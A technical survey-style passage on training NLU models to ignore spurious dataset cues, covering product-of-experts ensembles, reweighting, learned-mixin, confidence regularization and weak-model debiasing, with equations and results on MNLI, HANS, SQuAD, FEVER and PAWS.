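A researcher who can describe the cue can change how a model trains on the existing examples, instead of adding new ones to repair the dataset. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a bias-only model, a small classifier whose inputs carry the cue and little else. They then froze it and trained the main model in an ensemble with it. The loss depended on the combined prediction, but only the main model's weights changed. Because the bias-only model already supplied what the cue could contribute, learning the cue again in the main model would reduce the loss only slightly. At test time, they used the main model alone.

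To counter word overlap in NLI, they gave the bias-only model five features of each sentence pair instead of the sentences themselves. Three features were whether all the hypothesis words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The other two measured how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. Overlap helps to separate entailment from the other labels but not neutral from contradiction, so the researchers made the bias-only model give neutral and contradiction equal probability. Both models were trained only on MNLI, but the researchers used knowledge of the heuristics behind HANS to choose the features.

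### Why the ensemble multiplies probabilities

Let p be the main model's probabilities for the labels and b the bias-only model's. The simplest ensemble is a product of experts (PoE), which multiplies the two label by label and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

Clark and colleagues justified the multiplication by splitting an input into the cue c and the rest of the input, r. By Bayes' rule,

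p(y | c, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(c | y, r)

They then assumed that c and r are independent given the label. This means, for example, that among contradictions the presence of "not" reveals nothing about the rest of the pair. Under this assumption p(c | y, r) is just p(c | y), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y | c)p(c)/p(y). The factor p(c) is the same for every label and drops out:

p(y | c, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(y | c) / p(y)

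An ordinary classifier learns the left side from the training data, and the bias-only model estimates p(y | c). If the product of the bias-only model and the main model fits the left side, the main model must supply the remaining factor, the prediction without the cue.

The formula for p̂ leaves out the class prior p(y). This makes no difference on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. If some labels were more common than others, the main model would learn p(y | r)/p(y), which favours rare labels more than the training data does. Clark and colleagues accepted this in their experiments on questions about images because they wanted to remove the prior anyway.

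The method only approximates the ideal case in the derivation. Researchers usually can't construct r, a version of the input without the cue, so the main model receives the whole input. It can still use the cue, but doing so no longer lowers the training loss much. The derivation also relies on a strong independence assumption, and one of the experiments below shows what happens when that assumption fails.

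### Gradients inside the ensemble

Multiplying p by b has the same effect as adding log b to the main model's logits before the softmax. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss therefore keeps its simple form, with the ensemble's probability in place of the main model's:

∂L/∂zₖ = p̂ₖ − yₖ

Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. The hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with contradiction as the first label. Because p is uniform, p̂ equals b. Training raises a logit when its signal in the table is negative and lowers it when the signal is positive.

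| Signal | Plain training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct logit, when contradiction is correct | −0.67 | −0.10 |
| On the correct logit, when the second label is correct | −0.67 | −0.95 |
| On the contradiction logit, when the second label is correct | +0.33 | +0.90 |

When the cue is right, the signal on the correct logit falls from 0.67 to 0.1 in size. When the second label is correct, that signal rises from 0.67 to 0.95, and the push against contradiction nearly triples. If the cue is right in nine pairs out of ten, as the bias-only output implies, the average signal on the contradiction logit is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, compared with −0.57 in plain training. The main model therefore gets no net push to connect "not" with contradiction.

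Plain training produces much the same signals once the model has learned the cue. The ensemble starts in that state, but the cue is in the part that the researchers will discard. PoE therefore doesn't restore the signal that gradient starvation removes from pairs like the violin example, where the cue gives the right answer. From the beginning, the main model learns little from those pairs and learns mainly from the exceptions. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that this effectively shrinks the training set. They would have preferred a method that makes the model solve such pairs without the cue, but suspected that this would require control over how it solves individual examples.

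### Reweighting and learned-mixin

Reweighting uses the bias-only model without an ensemble. Clark and colleagues multiplied the main model's loss on each example by 1 − b(correct label), so examples that the bias-only model confidently gets right contribute little to training. In the example with "not", pairs that follow the cue get a weight of 0.1, and exceptions get 0.95.

These weights weaken the cue but do not quite remove it. Contradiction is the correct label in 90 percent of the pairs with "not", and after reweighting it has 49 percent of their total weight. If the cue were uninformative, contradiction would have a third. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, describe dividing the loss by b(correct label) instead. In this example, that gives each label exactly a third of the weight, but it also gives very large weights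 to examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong.

Learned-mixin is a version of PoE in which the main model also learns how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

With g = 1 this is PoE, and with g = 0 it is plain training. The researchers computed g from the main model's last hidden layer and used the function log(1 + eᵗ) to keep it from going negative, so that training could not reverse the bias-only prediction.

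This extra freedom lets the main model learn the cue itself and set g close to zero. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), where w sets the penalty's strength and H is entropy, which is highest for a uniform distribution. When g is near zero, the bias-only part is nearly uniform and the penalty is large, so the penalty pushes g upwards.

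### Three artificial cues

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on copies of MNLI with artificial cues. In the Indicator version, they put a 0, 1 or 2 before each hypothesis, and this token matched the correct label 80 percent of the time. In Excluder, the token matched the correct label only 3 percent of the time, so it usually ruled out one label. In Dependent, they added a second token at the end of the hypothesis to show whether the first was informative. The second token was 0 in 80 percent of the examples, and in those examples the first matched the correct label with 90 percent probability. In the rest, the second token was 1 and the first was random.

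The bias-only model received only the first token. The main model was an older recurrent network. The table gives the main model's accuracy on test data with a random first token.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
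| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Plain, with random tokens in training too | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting hardly helped on Excluder. With one label ruled out, the bias-only model gives each of the other two a probability of about 0.5, and one of those is almost always correct. Nearly every example then gets the same weight, so reweighting is close to plain training. Reweighting needs the bias-only model to do clearly worse on some examples than on others. PoE doesn't have this problem because it uses all three probabilities, including the very low one for the excluded label.

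On Dependent, PoE over-corrected, meaning that the main model learned to predict against the cue. The bias-only model doesn't receive the final token, so it gives the label named by the first token a probability of about 79 percent whether or not the first token is informative. When the final token is 1, the true probability is one in three. The main model receives the final token and can lower the ensemble's loss by giving the named label too little probability, which cancels the bias-only model's error. When the main model is used alone, its probability for that label is therefore too low. It averaged 22.5 percent when the final token was 1, compared with 33 percent for an unbiased model.

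Learned-mixin gave that label 34.5 percent. It set g to zero when the final token was 1 and to about 1.9 otherwise, so it used the bias-only model only where the cue was informative.

PoE also seems to have left the main model partly reliant on the cue. On test data with the original cue, the PoE model scored 85.0 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for a model trained on random tokens. When the final token is 0, the first token is right more often than the bias-only model's 79 percent implies, and the main model can lower the loss by learning the difference. Training with a single bias-only model can therefore over-correct on some inputs and under-correct on others.

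### Results on HANS, SQuAD and image questions

For HANS, Clark and colleagues used BERT as the main model and averaged the results over eight training runs. The last two columns show the average of their scores on the three heuristics.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98% | 26% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 78% | 61% |
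| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 65% | 71% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98% | 30% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96% | 36% |

PoE raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 45 points and lowered it on entailed pairs by 34. Much of the change is therefore a shift away from answering "entailment", which by itself would not change the HANS score. The overall gain of 5.5 points came from the model getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but it did not improve on every heuristic. On the lexical overlap pairs, accuracy fell from 72.7 to 67.5 percent. Half of these pairs were entailed, but the PoE model answered "entailment" for only 36 percent of them, which looks like over-correction outside an artificial dataset.

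Reweighting, the simplest method, did best. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between training runs and speculated that the ensembles make BERT's training less stable. Researchers still use PoE as a comparison. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) again found that PoE and a variant of it were the most effective methods for BERT on HANS.

The ranking was different on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by marking words in a passage. In Adversarial SQuAD, the passage also contains a distractor sentence, which resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. The bias-only model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. On the harder version of the test, the main model's F1 score was 42.5 after plain training, 41.6 after reweighting, 47.2 with PoE, and 51.8 with learned-mixin and the entropy penalty. Learned-mixin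 with the entropy penalty also lowered F1 the most on ordinary SQuAD, from 80.6 to 75.9.

Without the penalty, learned-mixin had no effect on adversarial SQuAD (42.3) because the main model used the loophole and set g to 0.13 on average. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test sets because they had no other data with a similar shift, as they acknowledged. The scores with the penalty are thus best cases. The chosen strength ranged from 0.005 on an artificial cue to 2.0 on SQuAD. These SQuAD figures also come from a bias-only model that ignored pronouns and numbers, a choice based on how the test's distractors were written. Without that adjustment, PoE scored 44.4, and learned-mixin with the penalty scored 48.3.

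Learned-mixin did well without the penalty on a dataset of questions about images, where the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. The bias-only model received only the question type. PoE barely changed accuracy, from 39.2 to 39.9 percent, while learned-mixin raised it to 48.7. The question type predicts the answer better for some questions than for others, as the first token did in the Dependent test, and learned-mixin set g high where it predicted the answer well and low elsewhere.

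### Fitting what the biased model leaves over

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same ensemble from a different starting point. Their method, DRiFt, trains the main model to correct the errors of a frozen biased classifier by adding the two models' logits. Since adding logits multiplies probabilities, this is PoE. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

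L = −log p(correct label) + log Σₖ bₖpₖ

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalizes the main model for putting its probability on the same labels as the biased classifier. If the biased classifier assigns all its probability to the correct label, the two terms cancel and the main model learns nothing from that example. If the biased classifier assigns equal probability to every label, training proceeds as usual.

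He and colleagues demonstrated this limit by writing a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. When this prefix was correct in 90% of training examples, plain training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random prefixes, while DRiFt lost at most about 5. When the prefix was always correct, both methods performed at chance, because plain training could fit every example using the prefix alone and DRiFt received no training signal. They concluded that such a dataset needs new or altered examples.

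They also tried deleting every example that the biased classifier gets right, a cruder option that Gururangan and colleagues had considered. With a classifier built on word overlap, deletion lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5 to 51.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for DRiFt. The model trained after deletion had learned the opposite shortcut, treating word overlap as evidence against entailment, and it almost never recognized entailed pairs among the lexical overlap examples in HANS (its F1 for entailment was 10.0).

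How much accuracy DRiFt loses on ordinary data depends on what else the main model can learn. When He and colleagues trained a model against word overlap, its accuracy on MNLI dropped from 72.2 to 58.8 percent. The model compares words between the two sentences but ignores word order, so it can learn little else once overlap no longer helps reduce the training loss.

On HANS, DRiFt raised BERT's F1 for non-entailed pairs from 7.8 to 70.9 on lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 on subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 on constituents. F1 for entailed pairs also improved. But He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with DRiFt and only four without it, because DRiFt converged more slowly. Tu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning alone raises BERT's accuracy on HANS, so part of the gain may come from the extra epochs. Gains were much smaller on a test that appends irrelevant phrases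 such as "false is not true" to the sentences. In the negation part of that test, F1 for entailment rose from 2.4 to between 4.3 and 17.9, depending on the biased classifier.

### When the bias-only model is too confident

PoE can remove a cue exactly only if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that "not" goes with contradiction in 80 percent of pairs and with each other label in 10 percent, but the bias-only model outputs 0.9 for contradiction and 0.05 for each other label. To fit the data when the cue is the only evidence, the main model must output probabilities proportional to 0.8/0.9 for contradiction and 0.1/0.05 for each other label. Contradiction then gets 18 percent instead of a third, so the main model over-corrects when the bias-only model is overconfident.

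Xiong and colleagues proved a version of this for two equally common labels. Once the error in the bias-only model's probabilities passes a threshold, further error makes the main model agree less with the intended rule. They also showed that debiasing changes the best answer on in-distribution data exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the whole input justifies. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore reduce accuracy on both ordinary and challenging examples.

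Their remedy was to calibrate the bias-only model before using it, so that answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. The better of their two methods learns a linear adjustment to the log-probabilities. With PoE and BERT, it raised average accuracy over five runs from 62.0 to 65.9 percent on FEVER-Symmetric and from 84.0 to 87.1 percent on ordinary FEVER. For word overlap, it raised accuracy from 68.1 to 70.7 percent on HANS and from 82.8 to 84.1 percent on MNLI, close to the 84.2 percent of plain training. The HANS scores had standard deviations of up to 3.4 points, so the gain there is less certain than the one on FEVER. Calibration lowered learned-mixin's HANS score from 65.5 to 62.7 percent, but the theory doesn't cover that method, whose gate already rescales the bias-only model.

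In the same experiments, the smaller differences between methods on HANS mean little. PoE and DRiFt perform the same calculation, but before calibration PoE scored 68.1 percent and DRiFt 66.5. Weighting by 1/b scored 68.4 percent, so none of the three is clearly better than the others.

### Keeping in-distribution accuracy

Nearly all these methods lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary test data. Clark and colleagues were not surprised, because the cue helps on that data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, saw the loss as a warning sign. They argued that a model that had learned the task better should still get the easy examples right, and that one that now fails on them may just have become biased in another direction.

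Both positions are partly right. If the sentences are enough to determine the label, a model that understands them loses no accuracy by ignoring the cue. If the label is ambiguous, the cue carries extra information about what annotators chose, so ignoring it must lower accuracy. In one PoE model, however, Utama and colleagues traced most of the lost accuracy to examples that the bias-only model could solve, which are the ones that PoE trains on least. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

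Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps every example in training but asks for less confidence on the biased ones. First they trained a teacher, an ordinary BERT model, on the same data. Then they flattened its output t on each example according to β, the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label:

S(t, β)ₖ = tₖ^(1−β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1−β)

The main model, another BERT, learned to reproduce these flattened probabilities. If the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.9, the target becomes roughly (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). If β is 0.05, the target for the first label falls only to 0.89. The correct label usually remains the most likely, so the model still learns it from biased examples, but a confident answer based on the cue no longer matches the target.

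Over five runs, this method raised average accuracy on HANS from 61.1 to 69.1 percent, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3 percent. PoE reached 69.2 percent on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Training on the teacher's unflattened output already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4 percent, so part of the improvement was unrelated to the cue. The method also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points. It takes more steps than PoE, and *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes that the need for a trained teacher makes it hard to train everything at once.

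On paraphrases, confidence regularization preserved more accuracy but corrected much less. The table gives accuracy for BERT after training on QQP, separately for pairs that are paraphrases and pairs that are not:

| Training method | QQP, paraphrases | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.4% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
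| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Utama and colleagues attributed the weak result to the amount of bias in QQP. A model that used only word overlap gave the correct label more than 80 percent probability on 53 percent of the QQP examples, compared with 12 percent in MNLI. Most of the flattened targets in QQP were therefore close to uniform and gave the model little to learn from. The other methods gained on non-paraphrases largely by failing to recognize paraphrases. A debiasing method still needs some counterexamples, but it can make better use of them than plain training does. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data brought overall accuracy on PAWS to 77.1 percent with confidence regularization and 71.6 percent with plain training.

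### Training both models at once, and against several cues

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained the bias-only and main models together instead of in two stages. The models can share parts, such as a sentence encoder, but the bias-only model's loss does not update the shared weights, because that would train the encoder to pick up the cue. On FEVER-Symmetric, PoE raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5 to 66.3 percent without lowering it on ordinary FEVER. Utama et al. and Xiong et al. got only about 62 percent from two-stage PoE on the same test, averaged over five runs, so the larger gain may not be typical.

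They also proposed debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − b(correct label))^γ. With γ = 1, this is the reweighting that Clark and colleagues used. Their default, γ = 2, raised accuracy on HANS from 61.9 to 69.3 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for PoE. A higher γ reduces the weight of biased examples faster, and can reduce it too much when the cue is strong. In the earlier example with "not", γ = 2 would leave contradiction with 9 percent of the total weight, so a model could learn that "not" is evidence against contradiction. With γ = 3, chosen on the test set for comparison with Clark and colleagues, accuracy on HANS rose to 72.0 percent and accuracy on MNLI fell by almost two points.

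PoE multiplies probabilities, so it extends easily to several cues, with one bias-only model for each. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this with hypothesis cues and word overlap. The Hard column gives accuracy on MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| PoE with BERT, trained against | MNLI Hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No cue (plain training) | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis cues | 79.2% | 60.4% |
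| Word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 68.0% |

Training against both cues improved results on both tests, but training against hypothesis cues alone did not improve results on HANS. He and colleagues, however, had reported that F1 for non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 7.8 to 79.8 after training against a hypothesis-only classifier. That classifier isn't given the premise, so it can't detect overlap. Their gain therefore more likely came from the longer training or the variation between runs than from removing hypothesis cues.

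## Using a weak model when the bias is not known

Researchers could build a bias-only model for word overlap because they already knew about that cue. A new dataset may contain cues that nobody has looked for. Several groups therefore replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a weak model, an ordinary network with too little capacity, data or training time to learn the task well. It receives the full input and trains on the usual labels. If networks learn easy cues first, a weak model should learn those cues and little else, and its predictions can then replace the bias-only model's. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* describes this as capturing the bias implicitly, in contrast to models that receive only predefined biased features.

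### A full-size model trained on a small sample

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first tested how early in training BERT learns a cue. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30 percent of the MNLI training pairs. In 60 to 90 percent of those pairs, depending on the experiment, the number matched the correct label. They then tested BERT on one set in which the number always matched the correct label and another in which it never did. Early in training, accuracy reached 100 percent on the first set and fell almost to zero on the second. A single added token is about the easiest cue to learn, so this experiment doesn't show that BERT learns word overlap equally early.

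A model stopped this early follows the cue, but with too little confidence to be useful. After one pass through 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 0.4. A bias-only model with such even probabilities changes the main model's training very little. More passes over a smaller sample made the predictions confident. Utama and colleagues therefore chose a sample size and number of epochs at which their shallow model got 60 to 70 percent of the unseen training examples right and gave more than 90 percent of its predictions a probability above 0.9. They did not use a challenge set to make this choice. On MNLI, meeting both conditions took 2,000 examples and three epochs.

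They then froze the shallow model, ran it on the remaining training examples, and used its probabilities b to train a second BERT with reweighting, PoE or confidence regularization. Since the shallow model may pick up several cues at once, these methods discount more examples than they would with a model of a single cue. To recover some of the lost training signal, the researchers added annealing, which gradually flattens b during training:

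bₖ → bₖ^α / Σⱼ bⱼ^α

Here α falls linearly from 1 at the start of training to 0.8 at the end. If b is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), flattening lowers the first probability to about 0.83 by then. Under reweighting, the weight of an example whose label is the first class rises from 0.10 to about 0.17.

The table compares the results with those of earlier models trained not to rely on word overlap. Plain BERT scored 84.5 percent on MNLI and 61.5 percent on HANS.

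| Training method | HANS, known cue | MNLI, shallow model | HANS, shallow model | MNLI, with annealing | HANS, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 83.9% | 67.7% | 84.3% | 67.1% |

The shallow model worked about as well on HANS as a model given overlap features, but PoE lost 3.8 points on MNLI. Similarly, PoE with the shallow model raised F1 for non-paraphrases in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 for a word-overlap model, but lowered F1 for ordinary QQP paraphrases from 87.9 to 77.4. Annealing has to be mild. When the researchers let α fall to zero, the gain on PAWS disappeared, so a model can still pick up the shortcut late in training.

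A method that targets no particular cue might also help on datasets with different cues. On four other NLI datasets, confidence regularization with the shallow model raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 points. With a model of word overlap, it raised accuracy on two and lowered it slightly on the other two. This is the most direct evidence for not specifying the cue, though the differences are small.

### A small model trained on all the data

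Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, limited the model's size instead of its data. Their weak model was TinyBERT, a pre-trained network with two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, BERT-base. They fine-tuned TinyBERT on the full training set, where it reached 67 percent accuracy on MNLI, and froze it. Then they trained the main model with PoE, adding TinyBERT's logits w to the main model's logits m. In a second version, they also included the main model's own cross-entropy:

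L = −log softmax(w + m)[correct label] − 0.3 · log softmax(m)[correct label]

The second term keeps some training signal on examples that TinyBERT already solves.

To see what TinyBERT had learned, they sorted 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong. In 43 percent, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43 percent, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. The model was trained without any information about either cue. However, sharing five words is a loose criterion for long sentences, and a sample of errors doesn't show how TinyBERT reached its correct answers.

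| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs | MNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| BERT-base, plain | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, PoE | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base, PoE and cross-entropy | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

TinyBERT almost always follows the overlap heuristic. The main model's overall accuracy on HANS, the average of the two HANS columns, rose from 62.4 percent to 68.8 with PoE and 67.9 with the combined loss. The PoE scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points over six runs, so the gap between the two versions means little. On MNLI Hard, where hypothesis cues fail, PoE did no better than plain training. Evidently, even when the weak model finds a cue, the main model doesn't always improve on examples where that cue fails.

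### One-stage training on shared layers

Both designs train the weak model before the main model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) trained both at once. Their weak model is a small classifier attached to the third of BERT's twelve layers, and it adds about 0.5 million parameters. Earlier work had found that BERT's lower layers mainly encode words and syntax, which most known shortcuts rely on. The classifier gives each token an attention weight aᵢ and predicts a label from the weighted sum of the token vectors.

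Its predictions then affect how the main model trains, and the main model's predictions affect the classifier in turn. With b for the classifier's probabilities and p for the main model's, each model's loss on an example is its cross-entropy times a weight:

- main model: 1 − b(correct label) if b(correct label) is above 0.8, otherwise 1
- classifier: p(correct label) if p(correct label) is below 0.5, otherwise 1

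The first rule discounts only the examples that the classifier solves with high confidence. The second keeps the classifier on examples that the main model already finds easy. The method also adds random noise, scaled by aᵢ, to each token's vector at the third layer, so the tokens that the classifier relies on most become less reliable for the layers above. The researchers removed the classifier and the noise at test time.

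This gave an accuracy of 83.2 percent on MNLI and 71.2 percent on HANS, compared with 84.5 and 62.4 percent for plain BERT. Accuracy on HANS was 68.6 percent without the noise and 62.8 percent without the weights on the main model's loss, so the weights produced most of the gain. The comparison with the shallow model is not quite fair because Ghaddar and colleagues tuned the layer and both thresholds on the challenge sets, as they acknowledged, though they used the same settings for all three tasks.

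Their method has the layout of an ensemble but doesn't multiply probabilities. Wang and colleagues describe a version that does, called one-stage PoE. It uses the same kind of classifier on the lower layers and minimizes

L = −log p̂(correct label) − log b(correct label)

where p̂ is the PoE prediction, as before. The first term treats b as a constant, so only the second term trains the classifier's predictions. One-stage PoE needs few extra parameters and no separate training stage, but the two models share their lower layers, and any bias in those layers remains in the main model. That limitation led Wang and colleagues to apply the ensemble to attention as well.

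### Easy is not the same as spurious

All three designs treat an example as biased when a weak model solves it, but an example can also be easy because the evidence is plain. Suppose a pair contains no spurious cue, and the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 because it has learned that a dog is an animal. If 0.9 is also the right probability given the whole pair, the ensemble fits the data perfectly when the main model gives each label a probability of one third. The main model then learns nothing from this pair about dogs being animals, and can learn it only from pairs that the weak model gets wrong. This violates the assumption in the derivation of PoE that b depends only on the cue, because b also contains part of the evidence that the main model is supposed to use.

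Weak models do seem to learn such evidence. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models and tested them on MNLI examples that a classifier based on word overlap gets wrong. Apart from one run that failed to train, the models got 56 to 59 percent of these right, so they were using something besides overlap, though some of that may have been other cues. Ghaddar and colleagues give a clearer example, a contradiction between "his knees were bothering him" and "He was in tip-top condition". The pair has no negation and almost no overlap, yet their classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 when they trained it without the weights on its loss, and zero when they trained it with them. On the FEVER training data, the same weights lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.7 to 70.8 percent. A classifier on the third layer can evidently learn much more than the bias.

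Discounting such evidence can hurt performance on question answering. When Sanh and colleagues used PoE with TinyBERT on SQuAD, F1 fell from 88.7 to 83.1 on ordinary questions and rose only from 54.0 to 54.9 on the harder adversarial version. Adding the cross-entropy term raised these scores to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspected that the weak model had learned more useful information on this task, and that removing all of it was a mistake.

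The problem grows with the strength of the weak model. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger versions of BERT, up to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs improved up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak model, the main model scored 97 percent on non-entailed HANS pairs but 3 percent on entailed ones, so its overall accuracy on HANS was no better than guessing. It scored 28 percent on MNLI, which is worse than guessing.

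They attribute this to the shrinking number of examples the weak model gets wrong. A stronger weak model is confidently right on most of the training data, so those examples contribute almost nothing to training and the few errors dominate. A main model trained mostly on these errors can reduce its loss by avoiding the labels the weak model predicts, which would explain a score below chance. Fine-tuning the weak model on the same examples probably makes this worse, because a larger network can memorize some of the labels and then appear more reliable than it is. The shallow model in the first design avoids this because it predicts only on examples it was not trained on.

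### Calibrating the weak model

The shallow model is overconfident by design. It gets about 63 percent of the MNLI examples right but assigns a probability above 0.9 to nearly all its answers. Xiong and colleagues had shown that an overconfident bias-only model makes PoE over-correct, and they also tested their calibration method, MoCaD, on this kind of model. The simpler of MoCaD's two forms, temperature scaling, divides the weak model's logits by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing the predicted label. The other form is the linear adjustment that had worked better for known cues.

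| BERT with a shallow model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no shallow model | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| PoE, uncalibrated | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| PoE, temperature scaling | 82.1% | 69.9% |
| PoE, linear adjustment | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The linear adjustment lowered the shallow model's average calibration error from 7.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The main model recovered 1.6 of the 3.5 points it had lost on MNLI. The improvement on HANS is less certain, because the standard deviation before calibration was 2.4 points. Calibration helped more when the loss was weighted by 1/b, raising the HANS score from 64.7 to 68.2 percent, presumably because very small probabilities produce very large weights. It did not improve learned-mixin.

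These results are compatible with the advice to make the shallow model overconfident, though they seem to contradict it. The earlier experiment compared an overconfident model with an underconfident one, which gave nearly every answer a probability of 0.4. The overconfident model works better than the underconfident one, and a model with accurate confidence works better than both.

However, calibrating the weak model doesn't separate cues from real evidence. In the example with the dog, the weak model's 0.9 was already accurate, and PoE still discounted the pair. If a perfectly calibrated weak model had learned everything in the input, the ideal main model would give every label the same probability. Calibration corrects how much the ensemble discounts an example, but which examples it discounts still depends on what the weak model has learned.

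### Keeping the easy examples

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, asked whether an ordinary BERT solves the easy examples in the same way as the weak model. They took the examples that both models got right, deleted one token at a time, and recorded how much each deletion changed the correct label's logit. They then compared the two models' lists of changes by cosine similarity, which is high when the same tokens affect both models. To set a threshold for "different", they had two people judge 1,000 examples. Similarity scores predicted those judgements well.

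On MNLI, TinyBERT and BERT both solved 6,090 of the validation examples, but relied on clearly different tokens in 32 percent of them. The figure was also 32 percent when BERT was compared with a hypothesis-only BERT. On FEVER, it was about a third for a claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the weak model predicted "contradiction" mainly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. The two models agreed most often on refuted claims in FEVER, so BERT seems to rely on the cues most heavily there. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest discounting supported claims less than refuted ones.

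They call the usual discounting an unnecessary waste of training data. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not train a model that kept the examples in question, and they acknowledge that BERT may use a different shortcut where it differs from the weak model. On the other two thirds of the easy MNLI examples, the models did rely on similar tokens. The experiment does establish that a weak model's correct answer is a poor guide to how a larger model reached the same answer.

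Annealing and the extra cross-entropy term both put some of the easy examples back, but without regard to whether the evidence in them is sound. With PoE, both raised accuracy on MNLI and slightly lowered it on HANS. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep every example at full weight and change its representation instead. Their method, InterpoLL, uses TinyBERT only to sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. For each example in the first group, it picks a random one with the same label from the second and mixes their CLS vectors:

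z = (1 − λ) · CLS(easy example) + λ · CLS(hard example)

The share λ is random, between 0 and 0.5, so the easy example always dominates. The mixture still has the right label but a fainter cue. BERT-base trained this way scored 84.6 percent on MNLI and 75.6 percent on HANS, compared with 84.9 and 62.4 percent for plain training. The strength of the weak model mattered much less than it had for Sanh and colleagues. When BERT-large sorted the examples, accuracy on HANS was still 74.8 percent. This fits the idea that a stronger weak model does harm mainly through its confident probabilities, which InterpoLL doesn't use.

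### Tests on newer and larger models

Korakakis and colleagues also reran PoE with a small weak model on BERT-base. It reached 83.8 percent on MNLI and 71.8 percent on HANS, somewhat better than the original result. The gain didn't extend to tests that target other weaknesses. The model scored 62.3 percent on a set of stress tests for MNLI, compared with 62.9 for plain training, and averaged 69.5 percent on GLUE-X, a collection of tests from other domains, compared with 69.3. On a dataset of abusive tweets, accuracy on the minority groups rose from 35.6 to 56.5 percent, but average accuracy fell from 81.3 to 71.6.

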